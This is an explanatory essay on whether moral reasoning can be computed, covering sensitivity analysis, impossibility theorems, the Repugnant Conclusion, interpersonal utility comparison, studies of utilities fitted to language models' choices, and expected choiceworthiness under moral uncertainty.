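In the four-pair case, taking the middle swap first would be the right choice only if that swap were worth more than 14. Finding thresholds like this is called sensitivity analysis, and it is often more useful than the ranking itself.

In the example of the two health programmes, A had an expected total of 180 units and B had 160. If each of the ten people in programme B gains *u* units, B's expected total is 10 × 0.8 × *u*, or 8*u*. This is more than 180 when *u* is more than 22.5. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

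| Input | Value used | B ranks first if it is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per person in B | 20 | above 22.5 | +12.5% |
| Probability that B works | 0.8 | above 0.9 | +12.5% |
| Priority weight for B | 1 | above 1.125 | +12.5% |
| Benefit per person in A | 2 | below 1.78 | −11.1% |
| Probability that A works | 0.9 | below 0.8 | −11.1% |

The percentages are almost the same because the formula multiplies these inputs together. So the department can't use the thresholds alone to decide which input to investigate. It also has to consider how wrong each input might be.

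Suppose good trials put the probability that programme B works between 0.77 and 0.83. B's total would then lie between 154 and 166, and A would come first across that whole range. But the figure of 20 units came from a few interviews, and the department thinks anything from 10 to 40 is plausible, which gives B a total between 80 and 320. Another trial would therefore be a waste of money, and the department should instead find out more about what the programme does for those ten people. It only needs to know whether each of them gains more than 11.25 times as much as each person in programme A.

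Medical research, by contrast, cannot reveal the priority weight. A threshold of 1.125 is low, and most people who think the worse off should have noticeable priority will probably choose a weight above it. The choice of programme therefore depends on the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians. If the threshold had been 9, they could probably have agreed on programme A without settling that dispute.

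Changing one input at a time can miss a change in the ranking. Programme A still comes first if only the benefit rises to 21 units or only the weight rises to 1.1, but if both rise, programme B scores 184.8 and wins. B wins whenever the benefit multiplied by the weight exceeds 22.5.

We can vary the aggregation rule as well. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, describe four pairs with two possible exchanges. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, or pairs 2, 3 and 4 can take part in a three-way exchange. Pair 2 is in both, so only one can happen. If a lottery decides between them, different rules recommend different odds:

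| Rule | Chance of the three-way exchange | Patient 1's chance of a kidney | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest product of all four patients' chances | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| Best chance for whoever has the worst chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Patient 1 never gets a kidney under the first rule. Chang and colleagues also point out that an integer program returns only one solution. When several solutions are equally good, the solver's inner workings determine which patients are included, and nobody has made a moral choice between the solutions.

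They proved that any patient who could take part in some two-way or three-way exchange can be included in a plan that covers at most three fewer patients than the largest possible plan. This is useful to anyone who worries that fairness would greatly reduce the number of patients covered, though three fewer may still be too many.

### Rankings that go in a circle

A computer can also check whether someone's judgements fit together. Suppose a health official has said which programmes should get money first:

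- ambulances before dialysis
- dialysis before screening
- screening before vaccination
- vaccination before dialysis
- vaccination before leaflets

A computer can test the official's judgements by finding a programme that no other comes before, adding it to the end of a list, deleting it from the set and repeating with those that remain. If it deletes every programme, the judgements are consistent and the list is a ranking that fits them. Here it deletes ambulances and then stops, because each of the other four has another programme before it. To find the inconsistency, it starts with any of the four and keeps moving to one that comes before, until it reaches the same programme twice: leaflets, vaccination, screening, dialysis, vaccination. The judgements about vaccination, screening and dialysis therefore form a circle, and no utilities could fit them, because dialysis would need a higher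 utility than itself.

She might have noticed this with five judgements, but probably not with five hundred made over several years. The computer program would still need only a fraction of a second, since the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of programmes and judgements.

Giving up any one of three judgements would break the circle:

| Judgement she gives up | Order that remains |
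|---|---|
| Dialysis before screening | Screening, vaccination, dialysis |
| Screening before vaccination | Vaccination, dialysis, screening |
| Vaccination before dialysis | Dialysis, screening, vaccination |

These orders are equally consistent, and each puts a different programme first. To choose between them, she has to ask which of her judgements had the worst reason. Perhaps she put vaccination before dialysis after reading figures on lives saved, and dialysis before screening after meeting a patient. The meeting may have biased her or taught her something the figures left out. The program can't determine which, because its only input is the order she gave.

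When circles overlap, a program could suggest the smallest repair, which is to give up whichever judgement appears in most of them. That would be a poor guide to the truth, because if someone had one sound conviction and several prejudices that clash with it, the program would suggest giving up the conviction.

Some philosophers would keep all three judgements and deny that "better than" has to be transitive. On their view, one thing can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Even if they are right, the official has a practical problem, because whichever programme she funds first, she has said that another should come before it.

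### Proving that principles conflict

A group can end up in a circle even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose three officials rank the programmes like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Dialysis | Screening | Vaccination |
| Official 2 | Screening | Vaccination | Dialysis |
| Official 3 | Vaccination | Dialysis | Screening |

Two of the three voters put dialysis before screening, two put screening before vaccination, and two put vaccination before dialysis. Majority voting therefore gives the group no ranking.

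In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other method of combining rankings has a serious fault too. He showed that with three or more options, no method that always produces a group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are, can satisfy three conditions. First, if everyone ranks one option above another, the group must do so as well. Second, the group's order of two options must depend only on how each person orders those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Third, there must be no dictator, a person whose ranking the group always copies.

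Tang and Lin (2009) gave a new proof of Arrow's theorem in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*. They showed by hand that if a method worked for any larger number of people or options, another would work for two people and three options, so they only had to check that small case. Each person can rank three options in 6 ways, which gives 36 possible pairs of rankings. A method can give any of 6 results for each pair, so there are 6³⁶ possible methods, or about 10²⁸.

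That is far too many to check one by one, so Tang and Lin's program built each method a piece at a time and abandoned it as soon as it broke either of the first two conditions. In less than a second, it found the only two methods that satisfied both. One always copies the first person and the other always copies the second, so both are dictatorships. Tang and Lin confirmed this with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver took less than a second to process 106,354 statements.

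Tang and Lin then dropped the first condition and found that only 94 methods satisfied independence. Two were dictatorships, two always reversed one person's ranking, and six returned the same ranking whatever anyone thought. Each of the remaining 84 could return only two rankings. Tang and Lin inferred that independence is the main source of the difficulty because it is too strong. That is reasonable, but the count doesn't establish it. If we had excellent reasons to accept independence, the small count would only show how many methods it rules out.

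(A department that adds up utilities escapes Arrow's theorem, because it uses how much each person gains and not only the order in which each person ranks the options. It then needs interpersonal comparisons, which Arrow's methods do without.)

Tang and Lin used the same method to prove a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that is closer to everyday morality. Sen assumed that an option is better if everyone prefers it, and that at least two people each have the final say over one choice. Tang and Lin give the example of choosing what to plant in one's own garden.

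Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours who can each plant roses or lilies. Ann wants their gardens to match and Bob wants them to differ, but both would rather see roses in both gardens than lilies in both. We can then reason as follows:

1. If Bob has lilies, Ann wants lilies too. Since her garden is her business, lilies in both gardens is better than roses for Ann and lilies for Bob.
2. If Ann has roses, Bob wants lilies. Since his garden is his business, roses for Ann and lilies for Bob is better than roses in both.
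3. Both of them prefer roses in both gardens to lilies in both, so that is better too.

This is another circle. Two principles that sound harmless conflict as soon as people care about each other's gardens.

Computers have also discovered conflicts between principles that specialists had missed. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) studied how to rank prospects when we know what might happen but not how likely it is. They took 20 principles from the literature and tested the roughly one million combinations of them with up to eight possible outcomes. They had already proved that if principles of this kind conflict for a small number of outcomes, they conflict for any larger number.

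There were nearly 8.5 million cases, and checking them all at one second each would have taken about 100 days. The program saved time by skipping cases whose answers it could infer. If two principles conflict, for example, adding a third can't reconcile them. The search took about a day and produced 84 impossibility theorems. In each theorem, dropping any one principle removes the conflict for the number of outcomes considered.

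One of these theorems involves four principles that a paper published in 2000 had claimed were consistent. Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and 4, from best to worst, and let {1, 3} be a prospect whose outcome will be either 1 or 3.

| Principle | What follows |
|---|---|
| A middling outcome for certain is better than a gamble between a better one and a worse one | {2} is better than {1, 3} |
| Adding the same new outcome to two prospects never reverses their order | {2, 4} is at least as good as {1, 3, 4} |
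| A gamble between two outcomes is better than the worse of them for certain | {3, 4} is better than {4}, so adding 1 makes {1, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 4} |
| If two gambles have the same worse outcome, the one with the better alternative is better | {1, 4} is better than {2, 4} |

The last two rows imply that {1, 3, 4} is better than {2, 4}, which contradicts the second row. The proof is short, but the mistake in the original paper went uncorrected for three years. Even the correction did not show that the principles conflict.

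Geist and Endriss also used the program to find rankings that satisfy any three of the four principles. The ranking it found without the third principle places outcome 4, the worst outcome, above a gamble between outcomes 1 and 2. Hardly anyone would accept that ranking, which gives us some reason to keep the third principle. But this is only one example, and a less absurd ranking might break the same principle.

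### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known awkward consequence of adding up utilities needs no solver. Compare two possible worlds:

| | People | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| World Z | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion |

Everyone in world A has an excellent life. Everyone in world Z has a life that is barely worth living, in which the good only just outweighs the bad. If Z has enough people, its total wellbeing is greater than A's, and ranking worlds by total wellbeing then makes Z better than A. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

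Changing the numbers only changes how many people Z needs to have the greater total. If *n* people have *u* units each, a population at 1 unit each has a greater total once it contains more than *n* × *u* people. Here the two worlds tie when Z has 1 trillion people. If we raise the lives in world A to 1,000 units each, Z needs more than 10 trillion.

Changing the rule helps, but other rules have awkward consequences too. If the better world is the one with the higher average utility, World A is better, with an average of 100 against 1. But in a world where everyone is at −100, adding people at −90 would raise the average, so by this rule, creating more miserable people would be an improvement.

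Another rule subtracts, say, 5 units from each life before adding up. World A then scores 950 billion and world Z scores −8 trillion. But creating a hundred people at 4 units each scores −100, while creating ten people at −1 each scores −60. The rule therefore ranks creating ten people whose lives are not worth living above creating a hundred whose lives are.

Another argument, adapted from Parfit, reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that the greater total is always better. It starts with 10 billion people at 100 units and adds 10 billion others at 50. The new people have lives well worth living and harm nobody, so the result seems at least as good. Moving everyone to 80 units then raises the total from 1.5 trillion to 1.6 trillion and removes the inequality, which seems better again. So 20 billion people at 80 units must be better than 10 billion at 100.

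Each repetition of these steps doubles the population and lowers everyone's utility by a fifth. After 21 rounds, there are about 21 quadrillion people with 0.92 units each. Anyone who accepts every step but still prefers the original world has circular rankings.

### Whether deriving consequences is moral reasoning

Much of moral philosophy is working out what a principle implies. A utilitarian who has never thought about population size can learn from the table that her theory implies world Z is better, which gives her a reason to reconsider the theory. It seems arbitrary to call this moral reasoning when Parfit does it but not when a program does.

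But Parfit also saw which consequence was worth deriving. A program that can compare A with Z can compare any two other worlds, and most of the results would be uninteresting. Geist and Endriss had the same problem on a smaller scale. One of their 84 theorems is only that we can't both prefer and avoid uncertainty in the same choice. They had to read through the list and pick out the surprising ones.

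This reply shows only that Parfit did more than the program. A person's moral theory is better justified if she has checked what it implies, and the program does part of that checking.

A more serious difficulty is that the derivation is compatible with two opposite conclusions. It shows that if greater totals are always better, world Z is better than world A. Someone certain of the theory can validly conclude that Z is better, however repugnant that sounds, and someone certain that Z is worse can validly conclude that the theory is false. If we gave the program the extra premise that Z is worse, it would only report a conflict, as it did with the official's rankings.

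Telling the program how confident we are wouldn't be enough either. In the argument about adding people and then equalising, four claims can't all be true: that the additions make things no worse, that the equalising makes things better, that "better than" is transitive, and that the original world is better than the last one. A person's doubts about the four must therefore add up to at least 100%. If she is 90% sure of each, her doubts add up to only 40%, so a program could prove that she is too confident in at least one claim. But she could fix this by lowering all four to 75%, or by lowering any one of them to 30% and leaving the others alone.

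People also have to decide how to repair a principle once a consequence has discredited it. *The Morality Machine* describes Badger, in which students ranked moral principles and then applied them to hard cases. Some students thought it wrong to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, so they wanted to add a rule against causing suffering. Badger showed that this rule would also forbid diverting the trolley if it would only cut off the one person's foot. The students could limit the rule to "significant" suffering, but somebody would then have to decide whether losing a foot or a leg counts as significant.

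A theory might be wrong even if we accept all its recommendations. Fisher and colleagues observe that competing theories can recommend the same actions for different reasons. We could never find out which of those theories is right by deriving more recommendations.

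## Where the utilities come from

The health department took its figure of 20 units a head from a few interviews, and Jeremy's utilities came from a man deciding how to spend his Saturday. If a machine could work out such numbers from evidence, it would do much more of a moral calculation than the final sum. Economists have known how to measure one person's utilities since the 1940s. But their method gives each person a separate scale, and adding up different people's utilities requires a single scale for everybody.

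### Measuring utility with gambles

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent a person's preferences among gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Third, when she ranks A, B and C in that order, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to her as B. Fourth, mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which she prefers. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

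Suppose a patient ranks walking unaided first, walking with a stick second and using a wheelchair last. We give walking unaided a utility of 1 and using a wheelchair a utility of 0. Then we describe a gamble between those two outcomes and ask what chance of walking unaided would make it exactly as good to her as walking with a stick for certain. If she answers 0.7, walking with a stick has a utility of 0.7.

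The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we had used 250 and 50, the stick's utility would have been 0.7 × 250 + 0.3 × 50 = 190, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. Tomasik (2006) writes in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* that the utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same number to each. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different zeros and different degrees but the same temperatures being measured.

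The patient's answer also depends on how much she dislikes taking risks, so her utilities may not measure what Bentham meant by pleasure. Tomasik mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks they do, once we allow for people's limited ability to notice small differences.

### Adding Ann's numbers to Ben's

Suppose Ann and Ben have each gone through this procedure for two options, X and Y.

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Ben's scale doubled | New total |
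|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

X has the higher total, 13 to 12. But doubling Ben's numbers fits his choices equally well, and then Y has the higher total, 20 to 16. On the original scales, Ann is 6 units better off with X and Ben is 5 units better off with Y, so Y comes out ahead if we multiply Ben's numbers by more than 1.2. We can't work out the right multiplier from any choice that Ann or Ben would make for themselves.

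The choice of zero point doesn't affect which total is higher here, because adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities raises both totals by 100. It matters when the options contain different numbers of people. In the comparison behind the Repugnant Conclusion, each of the 2 trillion people in world Z had 1 unit. If we move everyone's zero up by 2 units, each has −1, and Z's total falls from 2 trillion to −2 trillion. We can't tell from gambles alone which zero marks the point at which a life becomes worth living.

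An obvious repair is to score each person's best option 1 and worst option 0. With only X and Y available, the two options then tie. Adding an option W, which Ann rates at 4 and Ben at −7 on their original scales, breaks the tie. W becomes Ben's worst option, so the gap between X and Y shrinks to a third of his scale but still spans all of Ann's. X now beats Y by 1.67 to 1, although W scores 0 and nobody will choose it. The repair also gives a person choosing between two desserts as much influence as one whose life is at stake.

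In the 1930s, the British economist Lionel Robbins doubted that any evidence could fix the multiplier. If Ann pays more than Ben for a concert ticket, she may simply be richer. Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who heard Bentham's theory explained and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he concluded that if one person treats everybody as equally capable of satisfaction and another does not, science cannot settle the difference between them. He objected only to presenting interpersonal comparisons as results of economics, not to making them.

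### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's compromise

In 1955 John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, proved that the sum itself follows from a few assumptions. He assumed that each person's preferences and the moral ranking of prospects all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the moral ranking treats two prospects as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. The moral ranking must then order prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

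A coin toss helps to explain why. Imagine that a hospital can give Ann and Ben 50 units each, or toss a coin and give one of them 100 and the other nothing. Each expects 50 units either way, so each is indifferent, and the moral ranking must be indifferent too. Adding up passes this test, with 100 units in every case. A prioritarian who adds up square roots fails it, because the equal split scores about 14.1 and the coin toss scores 10 whoever wins. She prefers the equal split even though neither Ann nor Ben does. (She may answer that morality should look at how people end up and not at what they can expect, which means rejecting one of Harsanyi's assumptions.)

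The theorem does not supply the weights. X ranks higher if Ann and Ben have equal weights, Y ranks higher if Ben's weight is doubled, and the theorem allows both because both are weighted sums. Harsanyi's answer was to imagine having an equal chance of being either person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. X would then be worth half of 10 plus half of 3, or 6.5, and Y would be worth 6. But this calculation already assumes that Ann's units and Ben's are the same size. To justify that, Harsanyi argued that people with the same biology and history would react the same way, so someone who knew enough psychology could work out how strongly Ben feels. If he was right, a machine with enough data could in principle make interpersonal comparisons. But Harsanyi accepted that no observation can directly test the assumption that similar people feel things equally strongly.

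Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that we often need much less than an exact exchange rate. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without matching his units to theirs. Under Sen's partial comparability, we allow a range of multipliers and rank one option above another only if it is better at every multiplier in the range. X is better if Ben's multiplier lies between 0.8 and 1.1, but we can't rank the options if it could be anything from 0.8 to 2.

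A range would also be enough for the health department if it lay entirely on one side of the 11.25 to 1 threshold between its two programmes. A computer can check these ranges quickly, even for thousands of people, but somebody has to decide how wide they are.

### Learning the weights from the public

Someone who thinks ethics can be computed can reply that nobody needs to enter the utilities by hand. A program can collect thousands of human choices and estimate the utilities that best fit them. Rachel Freedman and four colleagues tried this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, using participants they recruited online in 2016 and 2017.

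They first asked 100 people to name four facts about patients that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came next (53 and 5), followed by other aspects of health (44 and 9). The team kept these three and dropped the rest, including whether the patient has dependants, which 18 people had wanted to consider. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably explains part of its lead.

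The team then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. A new group of 289 people went through all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get a single kidney. From these 8,092 choices, the team estimated a weight for each patient:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Estimated weight |
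|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The estimates come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people choose one patient over another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. For the top two patients, this is 1 ÷ 1.236, or about 81%.

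In simulations covering five years, the ordinary matching algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient with a kidney. The team's version still arranged as many transplants as possible in each round and used the weights only to break ties. It matched about the same share of patients overall, but matched the kind at the top of the table nearly twice as often as the kind at the bottom. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

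The weights measure how often people agree, not how much they think is at stake, so they should not be read as utilities. If everybody slightly preferred one patient to another, the model would put the two weights very far apart. Taken as utilities, the weights would also imply that one patient from the top row matters more than four from the second row, whose weights add up to only 0.944. Freedman and colleagues saw this problem. Their participants had never compared different numbers of patients, so the team did not let the weights override the number of transplants. When they replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, the program matched almost the same patients. The survey had in effect supplied only a ranking, and adding up utilities requires more than that.

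A cheaper method is to describe a person's preferences to a language model and ask it to estimate their utilities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this method with six models on flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and the tickets cost $250 and $290. The first flight would leave her $50 better off and the second $90, so the second could cost $40 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $10, no single set of utilities fits its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, particularly between these two kinds of question, and averaging repeated answers didn't remove them. They didn't compare the answers with what real travellers wanted, but if each item has a single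 dollar value to the traveller, at least some of the answers must be wrong.

### Utilities inferred from a model's own choices

Researchers can also look for utilities in what a language model chooses on its own account. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which state of the world they would prefer and answer only "A" or "B". The team asked each question in both orders and fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

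P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the standardised gap between two outcomes' means into a probability. If the outcomes have means of 3 and 2 and variances of 0.5 each, the standardised gap is 1 and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The models' utilities also became more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

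The content of the utilities attracted more attention than their coherence. The team calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* people from each country, then found the numbers of people at which the curves gave equal utility, rather than asking for the exchange rate directly. If Japan's curve were ln *N* + 2.3 and America's were ln *N*, saving one Japanese person would have the same utility as saving about ten Americans. On such curves, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds no more utility than saving 10 instead of one. Hardly anyone would accept that as a moral view, whatever the nationality of the people saved.

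The question was also ambiguous, because a model could take it to be about which piece of news is better rather than whom to save. News that ten people have recovered from a disease that is rare in their country also implies that ten people caught it there. An exchange rate based on such answers may therefore differ from the rate at which the model would trade lives if it had to choose.

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when two options swapped places, models never picked the same position both times if one option was better in every way. They did so in 14% of cases when each option had some advantage, and in 42% when the two were equally good. Mazeika's team asked each question in both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, a sensible way to record indifference.

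Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around a single ranking. If a language model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, any statistical model of the kind Mazeika's team used, with equal variances, implies that it chooses A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. When GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should hit, it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

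The team's explanation is that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones for different answers. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If this explanation is right, a single utility for each outcome averages several rankings, though each answer uses only one. However, accounting for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities have more people also took 4.9 rankings. Cities have only one correct order by population, so several rankings can come from unreliable methods rather than several sets of values.

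Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found more coherence and less influence on behaviour. Utilities fitted to the choices of seven models correctly predicted an average of 94% of further choices. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models had room to improve, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. So models do not seem to try harder for outcomes with higher fitted utilities.

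That result matters a good deal to anyone who fears that models have dangerous goals, but it matters less here, because a model could supply sound utilities without caring about the outcomes. It is a more serious problem for that purpose that different ways of asking produce different answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) makes a similar point about surveys of models' cultural values, and warns that a few narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture.

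### From what people value to what is valuable

If researchers solved all these problems and could predict perfectly what people or models would choose, they would know what those people or models value. But a moral calculation requires knowing how good the outcomes are. A society in which most people despised a minority would give very reliable answers, but nobody should use them in that calculation. Mazeika's team called GPT-4o's exchange rate between Americans and Japanese a bias and looked for ways to remove it.

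A preference utilitarian would object that satisfying preferences is what makes an outcome good, so there is nothing further to find out. But few preference utilitarians would count every preference as it stands. Someone may want a medicine only because he has mistaken it for another. Most versions of the theory therefore count what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik points out that different ways of idealising preferences may lead to very different results. A program could follow any of them, but a survey of people's actual preferences doesn't determine which one it should follow.

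Surveys can still provide evidence about what is valuable. If people make independent mistakes in different directions, averaging their answers removes much of the error, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged this danger and reduced it by leaving race out of the descriptions, since most of their participants did not think it an acceptable reason to favour a patient. That was a good decision, but it relied on asking people which of their own preferences should count.

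Whoever designs such a system has to make at least three choices that affect the numbers:

- Whom to ask. The 289 people in the kidney survey were neither patients nor surgeons, and may not have been typical of the public. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match a synthetic citizens' assembly, with members based on American census data. This reduced its political bias, but an assembly based on another country's census might have had other views.
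- What to ask. People who choose between two patients cannot reveal how many patients of one kind they would save instead of one of another. A fact that the descriptions leave out, such as having small children, gets no weight at all.
- How to combine the answers. Suppose three people say that benefits to the worse-off patients in programme B should have weights of 1, 1 and 1.6. The average is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.125, so B ranks first. The middle answer is 1, so under that method A ranks first.

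A designer could hand any of these choices to another survey, but would then have to decide whom to ask about that, and how.

### Options on a par

Even with perfect information about what is valuable, we might not be able to give every option a number. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that two options can be on a par, meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Her examples include becoming a physician or an architect, and living in the country or the city.

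The usual case for this idea is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a student has thought hard about a career in law and one in graphic design, and judges that neither is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Now suppose the law career paid $500 a year more. It would be better than before, but the student could reasonably still judge it no better than the design career, so the original two careers were not equally good.

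No assignment of one number to each option can reproduce these judgements. If *L*, *L*⁺ and *D* are the numbers for law, improved law and design, then *L* = *D*, because neither career is better and so neither number can be larger. The improved offer is better than the original, so *L*⁺ > *L*. Therefore *L*⁺ > *D*, which means improved law is better than design, and the student denies this. Changing the zero or the unit of the scale makes no difference, because the proof uses only the order of the numbers.

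Chang's earlier work has an argument against the view that the two careers are incomparable. Mozart was more creative than a very bad painter, so we can compare those two. We can then imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad painter to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small improvement suddenly made comparison with Mozart impossible. So we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo, even if neither was more creative than the other.

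Parity would defeat a program that stores one number for each option, but not every program. Suppose we score the careers for security and creativity, and think that security should count for somewhere between 40% and 60% of the total:

| | Security | Creativity | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Improved law | 8.2 | 3 | 5.08 | 6.12 |
| Design | 3 | 8 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

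If one option counts as better than another only when it scores higher at every weight in the range, then improved law is better than law, but neither is better than design. The program can represent the student's judgements but can't determine which career she should choose.

This pattern could also explain the inconsistencies that Chawla and colleagues found. If the student chooses improved law over law every time, and law over design half the time, the rule they tested requires her to choose improved law over design every time. If she still chose it only about half the time, she would break the rule even though she had a single set of values and wasn't confused. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison along several dimensions as a possible source of such patterns, but they pursued a different one.

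John Broome, a philosopher and economist who is a critic of parity, has argued that the student's case involves vagueness instead. "Better career", like "bald", has no sharp boundary, and a small pay rise need not make the law firm's offer clearly better. On this view, every way of making "better" precise either ranks one career above the other or makes them equal, but we have not settled on one of these ways. The table above fits this account as well as Chang's, since we can read each weight as one way of making "better" precise.

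Other critics attribute the student's indecision to ignorance. They think one career is better for her, or the two are exactly equal, but she doesn't know which. If she can't tell whether law is much better or much worse for her than design, an extra $500 won't settle her choice. Each career would then have a number, though her choices wouldn't reveal it.

Chang replies that uncertainty, vagueness and parity call for different responses. Under uncertainty or vagueness, she says, nothing about the options themselves forbids us to choose arbitrarily, for example by tossing a coin, but when options are on a par, choosing that way is never permissible. She therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring a person in to make them.

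Tossing a coin to choose a career seems wrong, but the ignorance account can explain that too, because a student who might find out which career is better has a good reason to keep looking. Vagueness is harder to reconcile with Chang's observation, although a decision about the next forty years might deserve more than a coin toss however vague the comparison is. People's choices would give a machine little evidence about which of the three accounts is right, since all three predict that the student will hesitate and that $500 will not change her mind.

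## Whether the choice of moral theory can be computed

Programme A ranks first under act utilitarianism, and programme B ranks first under prioritarianism if the weight for worse-off people is above 1.125. A computer can apply either theory. To choose between them by calculation, it would need a score for each theory, and someone would have to decide what the score measures.

If we score each moral theory by how much total utility people would produce by following it, we assume that total utility is what matters, which prioritarians deny. Scoring theories by how many people believe them assumes that popular moral beliefs tend to be right. Any ranking of theories can be produced by some scoring method, so we can't use a calculation to choose a theory until we have picked the method. A second calculation could pick it, but that calculation would also need a standard, so the standard we start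 from can't be the result of a calculation.

Moor's limit on machines that set ends rests on similar reasoning, but the argument doesn't show that every starting point is arbitrary. Hardly anyone would object if a program used consistency as a standard and rejected a theory for contradicting itself. The important questions about any method of computing the choice are which standard it assumes and whether people who disagree about the theories could still accept that standard.

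### Acting on several theories at once

One approach avoids choosing a theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She is morally uncertain, meaning that she is unsure which moral theory is true.

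MacAskill and colleagues' default advice is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The formula, which also appears in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), has the same form as an expected utility:

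EC(*a*) = Σⱼ P(Tⱼ) × cⱼ(*a*)

P(Tⱼ) is the credence in theory *j*, and cⱼ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* under that theory. Suppose the health department has a credence of 0.7 in act utilitarianism and 0.3 in prioritarianism with a weight of 1.5.

| | Utilitarianism (0.7) | Prioritarianism (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Programme B | 160 | 240 | 184 |

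B has the higher expected value, even though the department is fairly confident in utilitarianism, which favours A. A is better by only 20 if utilitarianism is true, while B is better by 60 if prioritarianism is true. B stays ahead as long as the credence in utilitarianism is below 0.75.

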